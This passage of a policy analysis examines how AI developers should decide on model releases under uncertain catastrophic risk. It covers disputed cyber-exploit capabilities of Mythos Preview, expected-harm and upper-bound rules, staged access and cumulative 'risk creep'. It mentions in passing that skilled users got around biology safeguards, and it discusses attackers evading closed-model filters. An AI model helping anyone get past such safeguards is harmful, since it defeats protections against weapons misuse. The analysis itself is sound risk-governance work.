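Automated tests haven't filled the gap. When MCNAIR reviewed the same judgement for the previous model, it knew of no new automated test for the higher threshold since May (*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*). Anthropic has partly allowed for the uncertainty by adding protections before a model crosses the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* notes that it did this for Mythos 5 and proposes formal warning levels between the two thresholds.

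### Whether better hacking tools favour defenders

In cybersecurity, the main factual dispute is whether capable models help defenders more than attackers. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* quotes Anthropic's security researchers from the company's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. They expected defenders to benefit more once the security landscape has settled, though attackers could gain more at first if developers release models carelessly. One reason for optimism is that defenders can search their own code before they publish it, and once they fix a flaw, attackers can't use it against anyone who installs the update.

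The pessimistic case is that attackers, unlike defenders, can tolerate unreliable tools. An attacker whose AI agent fails nine times can try again. As Zhang argues, defenders can't fully trust today's AI tools in the systems that attackers are most likely to target.

These positions are compatible if attackers have the advantage for a while and then lose it. The important question for a release decision is how long the advantage lasts. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April, 271 of them thanks to Mythos Preview, so a well-staffed team with early access can fix flaws quickly. A hospital that installs updates once a year would stay exposed for much longer.

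### What Mythos Preview added

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it considered the model a large advance in finding software flaws and in building exploits, the working attacks that use them. Anthropic's best-known examples were a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, for which the model built a complete exploit by itself, and a subtler 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system.

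In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort reports an attempt to reproduce the analysis with eight smaller or cheaper models, several of them open-weight. Fort founded AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding flaws. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, later tried to recreate Anthropic's conditions more closely. The results depended heavily on how much help the models received.

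| Who ran the test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Mythos Preview | The whole program and a general request to find a flaw | Found and exploited | Found |
| Semgrep, with leading and open models | The right file and a general request | None found it | None found it |
| Fort, with eight smaller or cheaper models | The faulty function, some context and, for OpenBSD, a hint | All eight found it | One explained it fully, one partly |

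Fort acknowledges that his experiments don't show that open models could find and exploit these flaws on their own. He argues that a well-designed system can narrow the search first and then give a cheap model the right piece of code. But a model that reported a flaw in everything would also have passed his FreeBSD test. After a reader raised this problem, he gave six of the models the repaired code, three times each. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b recognised it as safe every time, and three models reported a flaw every time.

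Another replication supports Fort's point about the surrounding system. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Vidoc Security paired Claude Opus 4.6 with an open-source coding tool and reproduced the OpenBSD finding in all three attempts. Semgrep had also tried Opus 4.6, without success. GPT-5.4 failed in all three of Vidoc's attempts.

Sceptics also argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, which was publicly available. Some of them based the comparison on an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this version completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 later did the same. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts, as well as a second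 simulation that no earlier model had completed. Neither simulation had active defenders, so the results don't show whether the model could break into a well-protected network.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit building. It estimated that the newer version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). On one of the harder benchmarks, Mythos Preview built exploits of the most serious kind for 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so for one or two.

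The evidence for a leap in finding flaws is weaker. Twenty-one organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Fort says that AISLE's system then found six more, and AISLE reports three in FreeBSD that Anthropic's scan had missed. These results are for AISLE's full system, so they don't show what a small model can do alone.

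Anthropic was therefore right about exploits, but its claim about finding flaws is still unproven. The sceptics' strongest point is that cheap models can find serious flaws once a good system narrows the search. If that is true, Mythos Preview added less to the risk than Anthropic suggested, but the open-weight models that anyone can already download are more dangerous than their developers assumed.

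### Who has a reason to exaggerate

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, called the Mythos announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. A company can have both commercial and safety reasons for the same decision, and a shortage of computing capacity wouldn't reduce the model's hacking ability.

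Critics also suspect developers of understating danger, since a company can sell a model more widely if it falls below a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and the company has judged every model it has announced since then to be below it. A careful critic therefore has to check the wording of the threshold as well as the test results, although this doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to let its models pass.

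The critics have interests too. AISLE competes with the product it criticised, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* says that Bruce Schneier, a security expert who dismissed the announcement as hype and cited AISLE's research, apparently advises the company. Since every side has incentives, motives can't show which way an estimate is wrong. AISI's tests are more useful here because AISI is a government institute with no model to sell, although it depended on Anthropic for access and first received a weaker version.

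Developers also hold most of the evidence about real misuse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* welcomes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described people trying to use its models for potentially dangerous biology, among other things. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in each case. The report is better evidence than speculation about whether anyone would try, but it can include only the attempts Anthropic noticed.

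### How much a rare disaster should count

Even people who agree about the probabilities may want different rules. According to *Five Things* (2026), when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, its safeguards were so sensitive that they blocked any question about biology, yet skilled users could still get around them. In August, Anthropic reduced the biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It kept the blocks on work such as virology and toxicology.

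Supporters of the change can argue that the old filter definitely harmed thousands of legitimate researchers to prevent an unlikely misuse. Opponents can argue that each researcher lost only a little, whereas one dangerous answer could contribute to an epidemic among people who never agreed to the risk.

Suppose two experts agree that a looser filter would save 200 lives a year by speeding up medical research, and would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 1.4 million people by 0.01 percentage points. The added risk amounts to 140 expected deaths a year, so an expert who counts every expected death equally would loosen the filter. One who gives double weight to deaths imposed on people without their consent would count those deaths as 280 and keep the current filter. Better testing could change either estimate, but it wouldn't resolve their disagreement about how to weight the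 deaths.

### Which disputes more data could settle

Researchers could settle the argument over Mythos Preview fairly cheaply by giving each model the same code, instructions and budget, then counting the real flaws, false alarms and working exploits. They could also measure how quickly attackers exploit newly discovered flaws and how quickly different organisations fix them. Within a year or two, this would show much more clearly how long attackers keep their advantage.

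A larger laboratory trial with current models would show whether novices now get substantial help, but researchers would still have no good way to measure how many people would attempt an attack.

Waiting for events won't do much to settle disagreements about biological risk. If the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, there is a 97% chance of ten years without one. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. Ten quiet years would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine predictions about how such an attack will happen. Checking them after an attack would be a good way to hold experts to their claims, but the results would come too late to inform the relevant release decision.

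Disputes about trust depend partly on who produces the data. If an outside tester had full access to the model, experts would not have to take the company's word for its test scores. A company could also reduce suspicion by stating in advance which result would change its mind. Someone would still have to judge what the scores mean for a real weapons project. No experiment can determine how much medical research is worth losing to avoid a small chance of an epidemic, so a developer should state that choice separately from its estimate of the risk.

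## What should a release rule do with an uncertain estimate?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model even if experts can't agree how dangerous it is. The developer can base this decision on its best guess of the added risk, the expected harm, an upper bound, or the chance that the risk exceeds its limit. These rules can lead to different decisions from the same evidence. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.

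### Four rules for one estimate

Suppose a release would bring 10 units of benefit, and a catastrophe would do 1,000,000 units of harm. The developer's best guess is that the release adds 5 in a million to the chance of a catastrophe. The expected harm is then 5 units, so the release looks worthwhile. Expected harm would equal the benefit at 10 in a million, so the developer sets its limit there.

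But the developer is very unsure of the 5. It describes its uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the true value is as likely to be ten times higher than the best guess as ten times lower. The median is 5 in a million, and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm (the log-standard deviation) is 2, so there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the true value is between 0.7 and 37 in a million.

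The average of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = 5 × e² ≈ 37 in a million

The expected harm is therefore about 37 units, not 5, and the developer should withhold the model. The true risk can be at most 5 in a million below the best guess, but it can be hundreds in a million above it, and those high values raise the average.

With the same best guess, a smaller spread would reverse the decision. If the log-standard deviation were 1, the expected harm would be 8.2 units and the developer could release the model. The decision changes at about 1.2.

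| Rule (illustrative numbers) | Log-standard deviation of 1 | Log-standard deviation of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess must be below 10 | 5: release | 5: release |
| Expected harm must be below 10 | 8.2: release | 37: withhold |
| 95% upper bound must be below 10 | 26: withhold | 134: withhold |
| Chance of exceeding 10 must be below 30% | 24%: release | 36%: withhold |

A log-standard deviation of 2 puts the upper quartile at about 15 times the lower one, which isn't extreme. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on epidemics, the upper quartile was 200 times the lower. That spread reflects disagreement among respondents rather than one person's uncertainty, but a developer that reads such a survey can hardly be confident that its own estimate is right to within a factor of two.

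The best-guess rule is the easiest to explain and the worst for rare catastrophes, because it treats a thoroughly tested model and a barely tested one alike. Expected harm is better in principle because it weights each possibility by both its likelihood and its severity, but it depends heavily on the part of the distribution that nobody can check. With a log-standard deviation of 2, the worst 5% of possibilities account for about 64% of the expected harm. If an analyst dismissed the worst 10% as unrealistic, the expected harm would fall from 37 units to 9.7, and the developer could release the model.

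The last two rules in the table are closely related, because requiring a 95% upper bound below the limit is the same as allowing at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. The developer's choice is therefore how large a chance to allow. Neither rule depends on how far above the limit the risk might be. Suppose one model has a 40% chance of doing 12 units of harm and another has a 5% chance of doing 1,000. A developer that allows a 30% chance of exceeding 10 units would withhold the first model and release the second, even though the expected harm is 4.8 units for the first and 50 for the second.

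For a rare and irreversible catastrophe, expected harm seems to be the best main rule if the developer publishes the range and explains how it chose the worst cases. An upper bound is a useful second check because it gives developers a reason to test. Testing can narrow the range enough for a model to be approved, even if the developer's best guess doesn't change. DeepSeek's unspecified safety margin could work like an upper bound if the company widened it when it was less certain.

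### What a clean test can rule out

An upper bound is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this question as a statistical test. The developer chooses a success rate it would consider dangerous, then asks whether the results are strong enough to conclude that the true rate is lower. They found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability were too small to support the policy claims based on them.

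If a model produces no harmful result in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful results is roughly 3/n. AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean result on a test of that size shows only that the rate is probably below about 0.6%. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 clean trials.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. After 520 clean answers, the chance that the model has the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 43%. The same test is much more informative about common harms, and Kaur disagrees that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

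A developer that wants to rule out a danger should spend its money on tests that dangerous models pass and acceptable ones fail, rather than on thousands of extra questions. Kaur gives a hypothetical example of a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time on a dangerous model and 10% of the time on an acceptable one. When the harm occurs once in 1,000 prompts, one failed attempt with that procedure is as reassuring as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark. But a procedure that succeeds equally often on both kinds of model provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

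### When waiting is worth the cost

The four rules cover only releasing a model or withholding it, but a developer can also wait and learn more. Suppose a release would bring 10 units of benefit, with a 10% chance that the model would do 80 units of harm and a 90% chance that it would do none. The expected harm is 8 units, so releasing now has an expected net benefit of 2 units.

Suppose the developer can run a test that shows for certain whether the model is safe, but the delay reduces the benefit of release by 2 units. The developer then releases the model if it is safe, gaining 8 units, and withholds it if it is dangerous, gaining nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 units, over three times as much as releasing now.

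Economists call this option value. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when companies should adopt AI, summarises the general result that a firm facing an irreversible investment with an uncertain payoff should usually require more than a positive expected value before it commits. Publishing weights is also irreversible, so an expected gain of 2 units isn't a good enough reason to publish today if the developer could gain 7.2 by waiting.

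Releasing immediately is better than waiting if the delay would sacrifice too much of the benefit or if danger is too unlikely. In the example, the developer should release immediately if the delay would sacrifice more than about 7.8 of the 10 units of benefit. If the delay would sacrifice 2 units, the developer should wait only if the chance of danger is above about 2.8%.

Waiting for an imperfect test can still be better than releasing the model immediately. If the test never flags a safe model but misses half of the dangerous ones, waiting is worth 3.6 units. Such a test has to catch at least 28% of dangerous models for waiting to be better than immediate release. Without any test, waiting is worth 0 units, because the developer loses 2 units of benefit and then takes the same risk.

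The test result also has to be able to change the release decision. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites earlier work warning that a series of decisions is a real option only if the later choice is meaningful. If a company has already announced a launch date and would release the model whatever the result, it gains only the appearance of caution from the test.

Information can also go out of date. Anthropic has had this problem with laboratory trials, which take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses in AI development in which researchers learn about safety, and allows their knowledge to lose value as models improve. If half of the knowledge remains useful after each step in capability, only a quarter is still useful after two. The paper concludes that learning first isn't always best, partly because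 stronger models may make later research more productive, although postponing the research leaves earlier hazards without its protection.

A delay can also reduce the risk itself if defenders use the time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models a period in which selected defenders have a model before its weights become public. The chance that they finish deploying it within time τ is 1 − e^(−μτ), where μ is the rate at which they work. If deployment takes six months on average, a three-month head start gives them a 39% chance of finishing and a year gives them 86%. A second year adds only about 12 points, while the public still goes without the model's benefits. The developer gains less from waiting if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere in the meantime.

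*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game between an attacker and a defender to compare releasing a model to everyone with releasing it to defenders first. In its simulations, defenders gained from being more capable than attackers, not from both sides becoming more capable. This supports early access for defenders, but only while attackers are behind. A developer that waits until its competitors have caught up may give defenders no advantage.

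### Buying information with staged access

A developer that delays release to test a model can recover some of the lost benefit by giving some people access during the test. In the last example, suppose hosted access recovers 1.5 of the 2 units lost to the delay. Suppose also that, if the model is dangerous, hosted users do 5 units of net harm before the developer ends their access. The plan's expected value is then (0.9 × 9.5) − (0.1 × 5) = 8.05 units, compared with 7.2 if no one has access during the test.

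Thinking Machines proposes releasing a model in stages before publishing its weights. Defenders could use a hosted model to find and fix weaknesses, and vetted groups could then fine-tune it on the company's servers. Vetted safety researchers could examine its internal workings, and the public could use a monitored version. Hosted fine-tuning is particularly useful because outsiders can adapt the model much as they would an open one, while the company can still watch for misuse and withdraw access.

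The company says these stages need not end in open weights, and that each one should widen access only when the evidence supports it. It admits it hasn't settled what evidence should justify the next step or how uncertainty should affect the decision. These are the hardest questions, and without answers a company can treat every uneventful month as a reason to widen access further.

A month of hosted access without serious misuse can be weak evidence that releasing the weights is safe, because people who plan serious attacks may avoid a monitored service and wait for the weights. Developers can learn more from hosted access about what ordinary users do, how often the filters fail and what the model can do with good tools. A developer should therefore decide before each stage of release what it expects to learn and which result would stop it from going further.

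*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple way to include the form of release in an estimate of expected harm. The estimate is multiplied by a number that is 1 for public API access, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for open weights. Suppose a model would do 4 units of expected harm through a public API. If the multiplier is 0.25 for vetted users and 3 for open weights, expected harm would be 1 unit with vetted users and 12 with open weights. A developer with a limit of 10 could offer the model to everyone through the API but not release its weights. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the multipliers have the least evidence of any part of their method. Staged access would therefore be valuable partly as a way to measure them.

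### How noise can look like inconsistency

Even a developer that always follows its rule will sometimes make decisions that look inconsistent. Suppose its limit is 10, and two models have true risks of 9 and 11. The developer has only estimates of these risks, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 3.

The estimate for the safer model has a 37% chance of coming out above 10, in which case the developer will withhold that model. The estimate for the riskier model has a 37% chance of coming out below 10, in which case the developer will release it. If the errors are independent, the developer will make both mistakes about 14% of the time (0.37 × 0.37). It will make both decisions correctly only about 40% of the time (0.63 × 0.63). In the remaining cases it will release both models or withhold both.

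A critic who later learned the true risks might conclude that the company had bent its rule, when it had only been unlucky. A single reversal is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. The evidence is stronger if nearly every surprising estimate permits a launch, because random errors should sometimes lead a company to withhold a profitable model.

A safety margin reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If the developer releases only models with estimates below 7, its chance of releasing the riskier model falls from 37% to 9%, but its chance of withholding the safer one rises from 37% to 75%. More testing can reduce both errors. If the developer averages nine independent estimates, the standard deviation falls from 3 to 1, and it releases the riskier model while withholding the safer one only about 2.5% of the time. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all nine tests share, such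 as a poor assumption about attackers.

Repeated tests can also make the rule easier to abuse. If the developer tests the riskier model three times and counts only the lowest estimate, the model has a 75% chance of passing. To check a decision, an outsider therefore needs to know how many times the developer ran the test and how it combined the results.

### Safeguards for risks a company can't rule out

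In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not concluded that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. The company therefore "could not rule out the need" for the stronger protections.

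Anthropic's policy at the time required the protections unless the company had established that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold, according to Anthropic's announcement. This resembles a limit on the chance of exceeding a threshold, but the policy didn't specify the largest acceptable chance.

The rule did distinguish between models. On the same tests, the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved only modestly and didn't come close to the threshold. Anthropic also said it might remove the protections from Opus 4 if further tests cleared it.

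OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met its High threshold for biology, but it treated the model as High and activated the corresponding safeguards.

The test results were mixed:

- On virology troubleshooting, the model scored no higher than earlier ones, though all of them beat the average human expert.
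- On mistakes in laboratory protocols, it scored higher than earlier models but lower than the median scientist.
- It answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5.
- Seven experts who tried the model thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

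A best-guess rule might well have put this model below the threshold. But OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had already been close to High, and that several small improvements could together push a model over the threshold even if none looked important alone. This is a good reason not to judge each model only by how much it improves on the last one. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praised the decision as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. When OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month, it classified the main reasoning model as High in almost the same words.

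Both decisions seem right, mainly because the precautions were a small burden compared with the possible harm. Anthropic's new filters blocked a narrow range of material, at first only material about biological weapons. They added moderate computing costs, and vetted users could apply for exemptions.

The more a precaution reduces a model's benefit, the higher the chance of danger should be to justify it. Suppose again that a dangerous model would do 80 units of harm. If a filter reduces the benefit by 0.2 units and prevents 90% of the harm, it is worth adding when the chance of danger is above about 0.3%. Withholding the model loses all 10 units of benefit, so if waiting is not an option, withholding is worthwhile only above 12.5%. The same evidence could therefore justify adding a filter but not withholding the model.

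This makes the two decisions poor precedents for open weights. Filters on a hosted service don't protect downloaded weights, so the developer's main choices are to publish, wait or withhold. Being unable to rule out a danger is a good reason to add a filter or run another test, but a weaker reason to withhold a model permanently, unless the developer also says how likely the danger is and what the public would lose without the model.

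### Turning a risk limit into a capability threshold

If developers derive capability thresholds from a risk limit, as Koessler and colleagues advise, they can deal with most of this uncertainty before they test a particular model.

Suppose a company will accept at most 0.1 percentage points of added risk per attempted attack. Its analysts estimate that the added risk would reach that limit if novices with the AI model could write a workable plan 60% of the time. Because the estimate is uncertain, the company sets its capability threshold lower, at 40%. If a trial later finds a rate of 45%, the company applies its safeguards without debating attackers and laboratories again.

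The advantage is that people choose the margin before they know which product it will affect. Koessler and colleagues describe the size of the margin as a trade-off between accepting too much risk and giving up benefits unnecessarily. They recommend a larger margin when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. Some regulators go further and are especially strict about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit allows an accident with ten deaths a probability of at most one in 100,000 a year, but an accident with 100 deaths at most one in ten million, which is 100 times lower.

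They also say that risk estimates should inform these decisions without determining them. If a company has good reason to distrust a risk estimate, it might keep a capability threshold that the estimate contradicts. Crossing a risk limit could also lead to something short of a ban, such as more tests, a warning to the board or a requirement to get a regulator's permission.

This flexibility is sensible, but it also gives a company an excuse to ignore an inconvenient number. To make that harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest that separate assessors each estimate one step of an attack, so that nobody can easily adjust the final answer, and that regulators check the estimates. They would also prefer regulators to set the limits, since the public would bear most of the harm.

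Anterola and colleagues tried to follow this advice but had evidence for only some of the numbers they needed. For hacking, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised those losses by 1% would add about $5 billion a year, or between $1 billion and $10 billion given that interval. They had to choose most of the other numbers themselves. For biology, they concluded that there was too little evidence to support any numerical threshold.

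At a meeting on thresholds held by AISI and the OECD, some experts said that such numbers were premature for AI in general because frontier systems were too new and too varied, with too few past accidents to learn from. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its industry began to discuss limits. Participants also warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgements behind it.

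Capability thresholds have also been hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its preset levels had been "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The advice of Koessler and colleagues moves much of the uncertainty to an earlier, calmer stage, but it doesn't help much if the tests can't show which side of the threshold a model is on.

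### Does "cannot rule out" end up restricting everything?

The main objection to a "cannot rule out" rule is that no capable model could satisfy it. Models keep improving, and tests can't prove that a danger is absent. Some critics therefore say that requiring developers to prove safety beyond reasonable doubt would amount to a ban on AI development. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly argues that relying on safety cases, the structured arguments some developers use to justify a release, may create a false sense of safety because they cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of.

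Anthropic's experience partly supports the objection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the company's new policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months after the ASL-3 decision, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. It had looked hard for that evidence, including by way of a well-funded randomised trial. Anthropic had adopted the precaution as a temporary response to uncertainty, and kept it because it was still uncertain.

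Karnofsky also describes how strict consequences can distort estimates. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause unilaterally. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. A rule meant to be cautious could therefore make estimates less honest.

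These are good arguments against attaching a drastic consequence to a small doubt, but they are less convincing against safeguards that impose little burden. The ASL-3 rule didn't stop Anthropic from selling its models, and Karnofsky credits the old policy with making them harder to misuse. Anthropic can also loosen a precaution while some doubt remains, as it did with Fable 5's biology filter.

The objection is part of a much older dispute over the precautionary principle. Under the moderate form of the principle, which governments endorsed in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The safeguards for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent are measures of this kind. Under the strong form, anyone who wants to act must first show that the action is safe.

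Critics of the strong form, such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argue that it gives no guidance because inaction has risks too. If a developer withholds an open model, a hospital may be unable to analyse an attack on its network. Someone who applied the strong principle consistently would have to forbid both releasing the model and withholding it. Critics add that many useful inventions would never have reached the public if their makers had needed to prove them safe, and that drug regulators have sometimes kept good medicines from patients.

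Defenders reply that society already expects manufacturers to show that bridges, electrical goods and toys are safe enough. AI developers are also better placed than anyone else to test their own models, and they would have little reason to look for dangers if outsiders had to find them first. But showing that something is safe enough doesn't require proving that it can never fail. An engineer, for example, shows that a bridge will carry a specified load with a safety margin.

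Official guidance doesn't always specify how certain a risk must be before the guidance applies. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) quotes advice from the US standards agency NIST that development and deployment should stop when "catastrophic risks are present" until developers can manage them sufficiently. This advice would stop almost every advanced model if any conceivable risk counts as present, but it would take effect too late to prevent a first disaster if only proven risks count.

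A workable rule can replace "cannot rule out" with a stated chance of serious danger, set higher for more burdensome precautions. It can also give each restriction a review date and specify the evidence that would lift it. For example, a developer might add filters at a 1% chance of serious danger but withhold the weights only at 10%, and review the decision to withhold them every six months.

The objection remains strongest for open weights, because withholding them deprives people of large benefits and the evidence needed to justify releasing a leading model may never arrive. A developer that keeps renewing its delay has in effect decided not to publish, and it should defend that decision by comparing the expected harm from release with those benefits.

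## Does comparing each release with existing models let total risk grow?

A developer can measure a model's added risk against a moving baseline or a fixed one. A moving baseline is whatever people can already use on the day of release, so each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. A fixed baseline is the set of tools available on a single date, such as 2023, no matter when the model is released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, which reviews developers' safety policies, found that companies do not consistently specify which kind they use.

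### The case for a moving baseline

Suppose a developer has trained a model that could help someone plan an attack, and three other companies have already published models that would help just as much. If the developer withholds its weights, the attacker can download one of the other models. Withholding them prevents hardly any harm, but it denies the model to researchers, hospitals and small businesses that would have used it. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning in their framework for open models, arguing that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

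A fixed baseline would overstate the effect of this developer's decision. The model might help an attacker far more than the tools of 2023 did, so the comparison would show a large added risk even though publishing the model would change almost nothing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists other drawbacks: threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a developer that keeps to an old standard could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards.

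A moving baseline is also practical. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note that companies can often compare two models meaningfully even when they can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues also think it is usually better to limit the increase in risk than the total risk for dangers that AI makes worse but didn't create, such as cyberattacks.

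The argument is weakest in its claim about lost benefits. If people can already download an equally capable model, they have most of the benefits as well as the dangers. The case for publishing is therefore strongest when a model is cheaper or better at ordinary work than existing open models but no better at dangerous tasks. Such models are probably easier to make in biology than in cybersecurity, where training data is harder to filter.

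### How small additions accumulate

Suppose two developers, A and B, take turns publishing models. Each follows the rule that a new model may add at most 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, compared with the models already available. Every model adds exactly that much.

| Release | Developer | Added to existing risk | Total added since the start | Limit of 0.05 points per release | Budget of 0.2 points for all releases |
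|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | 0.05 | 0.05 | Publish | Publish |
| 4th | B | 0.05 | 0.20 | Publish | Publish |
| 5th | A | 0.05 | 0.25 | Publish | Withhold |
| 12th | B | 0.05 | 0.60 | Publish | Withhold |

After twelve releases, the yearly chance of a disaster has risen by 0.6 percentage points, even though every release followed the rule. A fixed limit of 0.2 points on the total increase would have stopped the fifth release. If the chance started at 0.3%, the median forecast in the expert surveys on epidemics, it has tripled to 0.9%. For an epidemic that kills 1.4 million people, each release adds 700 expected deaths a year, and all twelve together add 8,400.

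The rule limits the size of each step but not the number of steps. A developer with a model that would add 0.3 points could publish five weaker versions first and stay within the limit every time. A percentage limit would be worse because the permitted step would grow with the risk. If each release could raise the current risk by 10%, twelve releases could more than triple it. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms for another reason: a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

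In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a substantial increase in total risk, even if each one appears acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and adds that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that companies may also get a false sense of safety by comparing themselves with one another.

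Developers may not notice steps this small, because no realistic trial can reliably detect a rise of 0.1 points in attackers' success rate. A developer could therefore honestly report "no significant increase" twelve times while the success rate rises by a large amount overall. Developers can partly guard against this by keeping an old model as a reference and testing each new model against it as well as the latest ones, because the combined effect of twelve steps is much easier to detect than the effect of one.

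European transport regulators use a similar-sounding rule called GAMAB (short for the French for "globally at least as good"), which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But GAMAB permits no increase in risk, whereas A and B allow a small one with each release. A new train also usually replaces an old one, while a new open model adds to the models people have already downloaded.

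In this example, A can limit the rise in total risk by stopping even if B carries on, though a supporter of the moving baseline might argue otherwise. If only A keeps to the budget, it skips its last four releases and the total rises by 0.4 points instead of 0.6. But this assumes that neither B nor any other developer publishes more often to fill the gap. If others would soon have published equivalent models anyway, A's restraint only delays the rise.

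### What attackers can already use

As in OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3, equal test scores can hide added risk if the closed model's safeguards stop most attackers.

Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.30% with existing open models alone, and would be 0.50% if attackers could freely use the best closed model. The actual chance is 0.32% because the closed model's safeguards stop most attackers. Releasing an open model with the same abilities would raise the chance to 0.50%, adding 0.18 percentage points, even though the two models have identical test scores. If the closed model had weaker safeguards and the chance was already 0.48%, the open model would add only 0.02 points.

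A developer therefore needs to test the closed model with its safeguards running and with the methods attackers use to get around them. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones, which is a good reason not to assume that an open and a closed model with equal scores are equally dangerous.

A model that is no better overall than existing ones can still add some risk if it is cheaper to use or has different strengths. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of hacking tasks that two models both solved every time. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. On tasks like these, an attacker could make about 45 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model. Williams and colleagues point out that two models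 with different strengths could do more harm together than either could alone.

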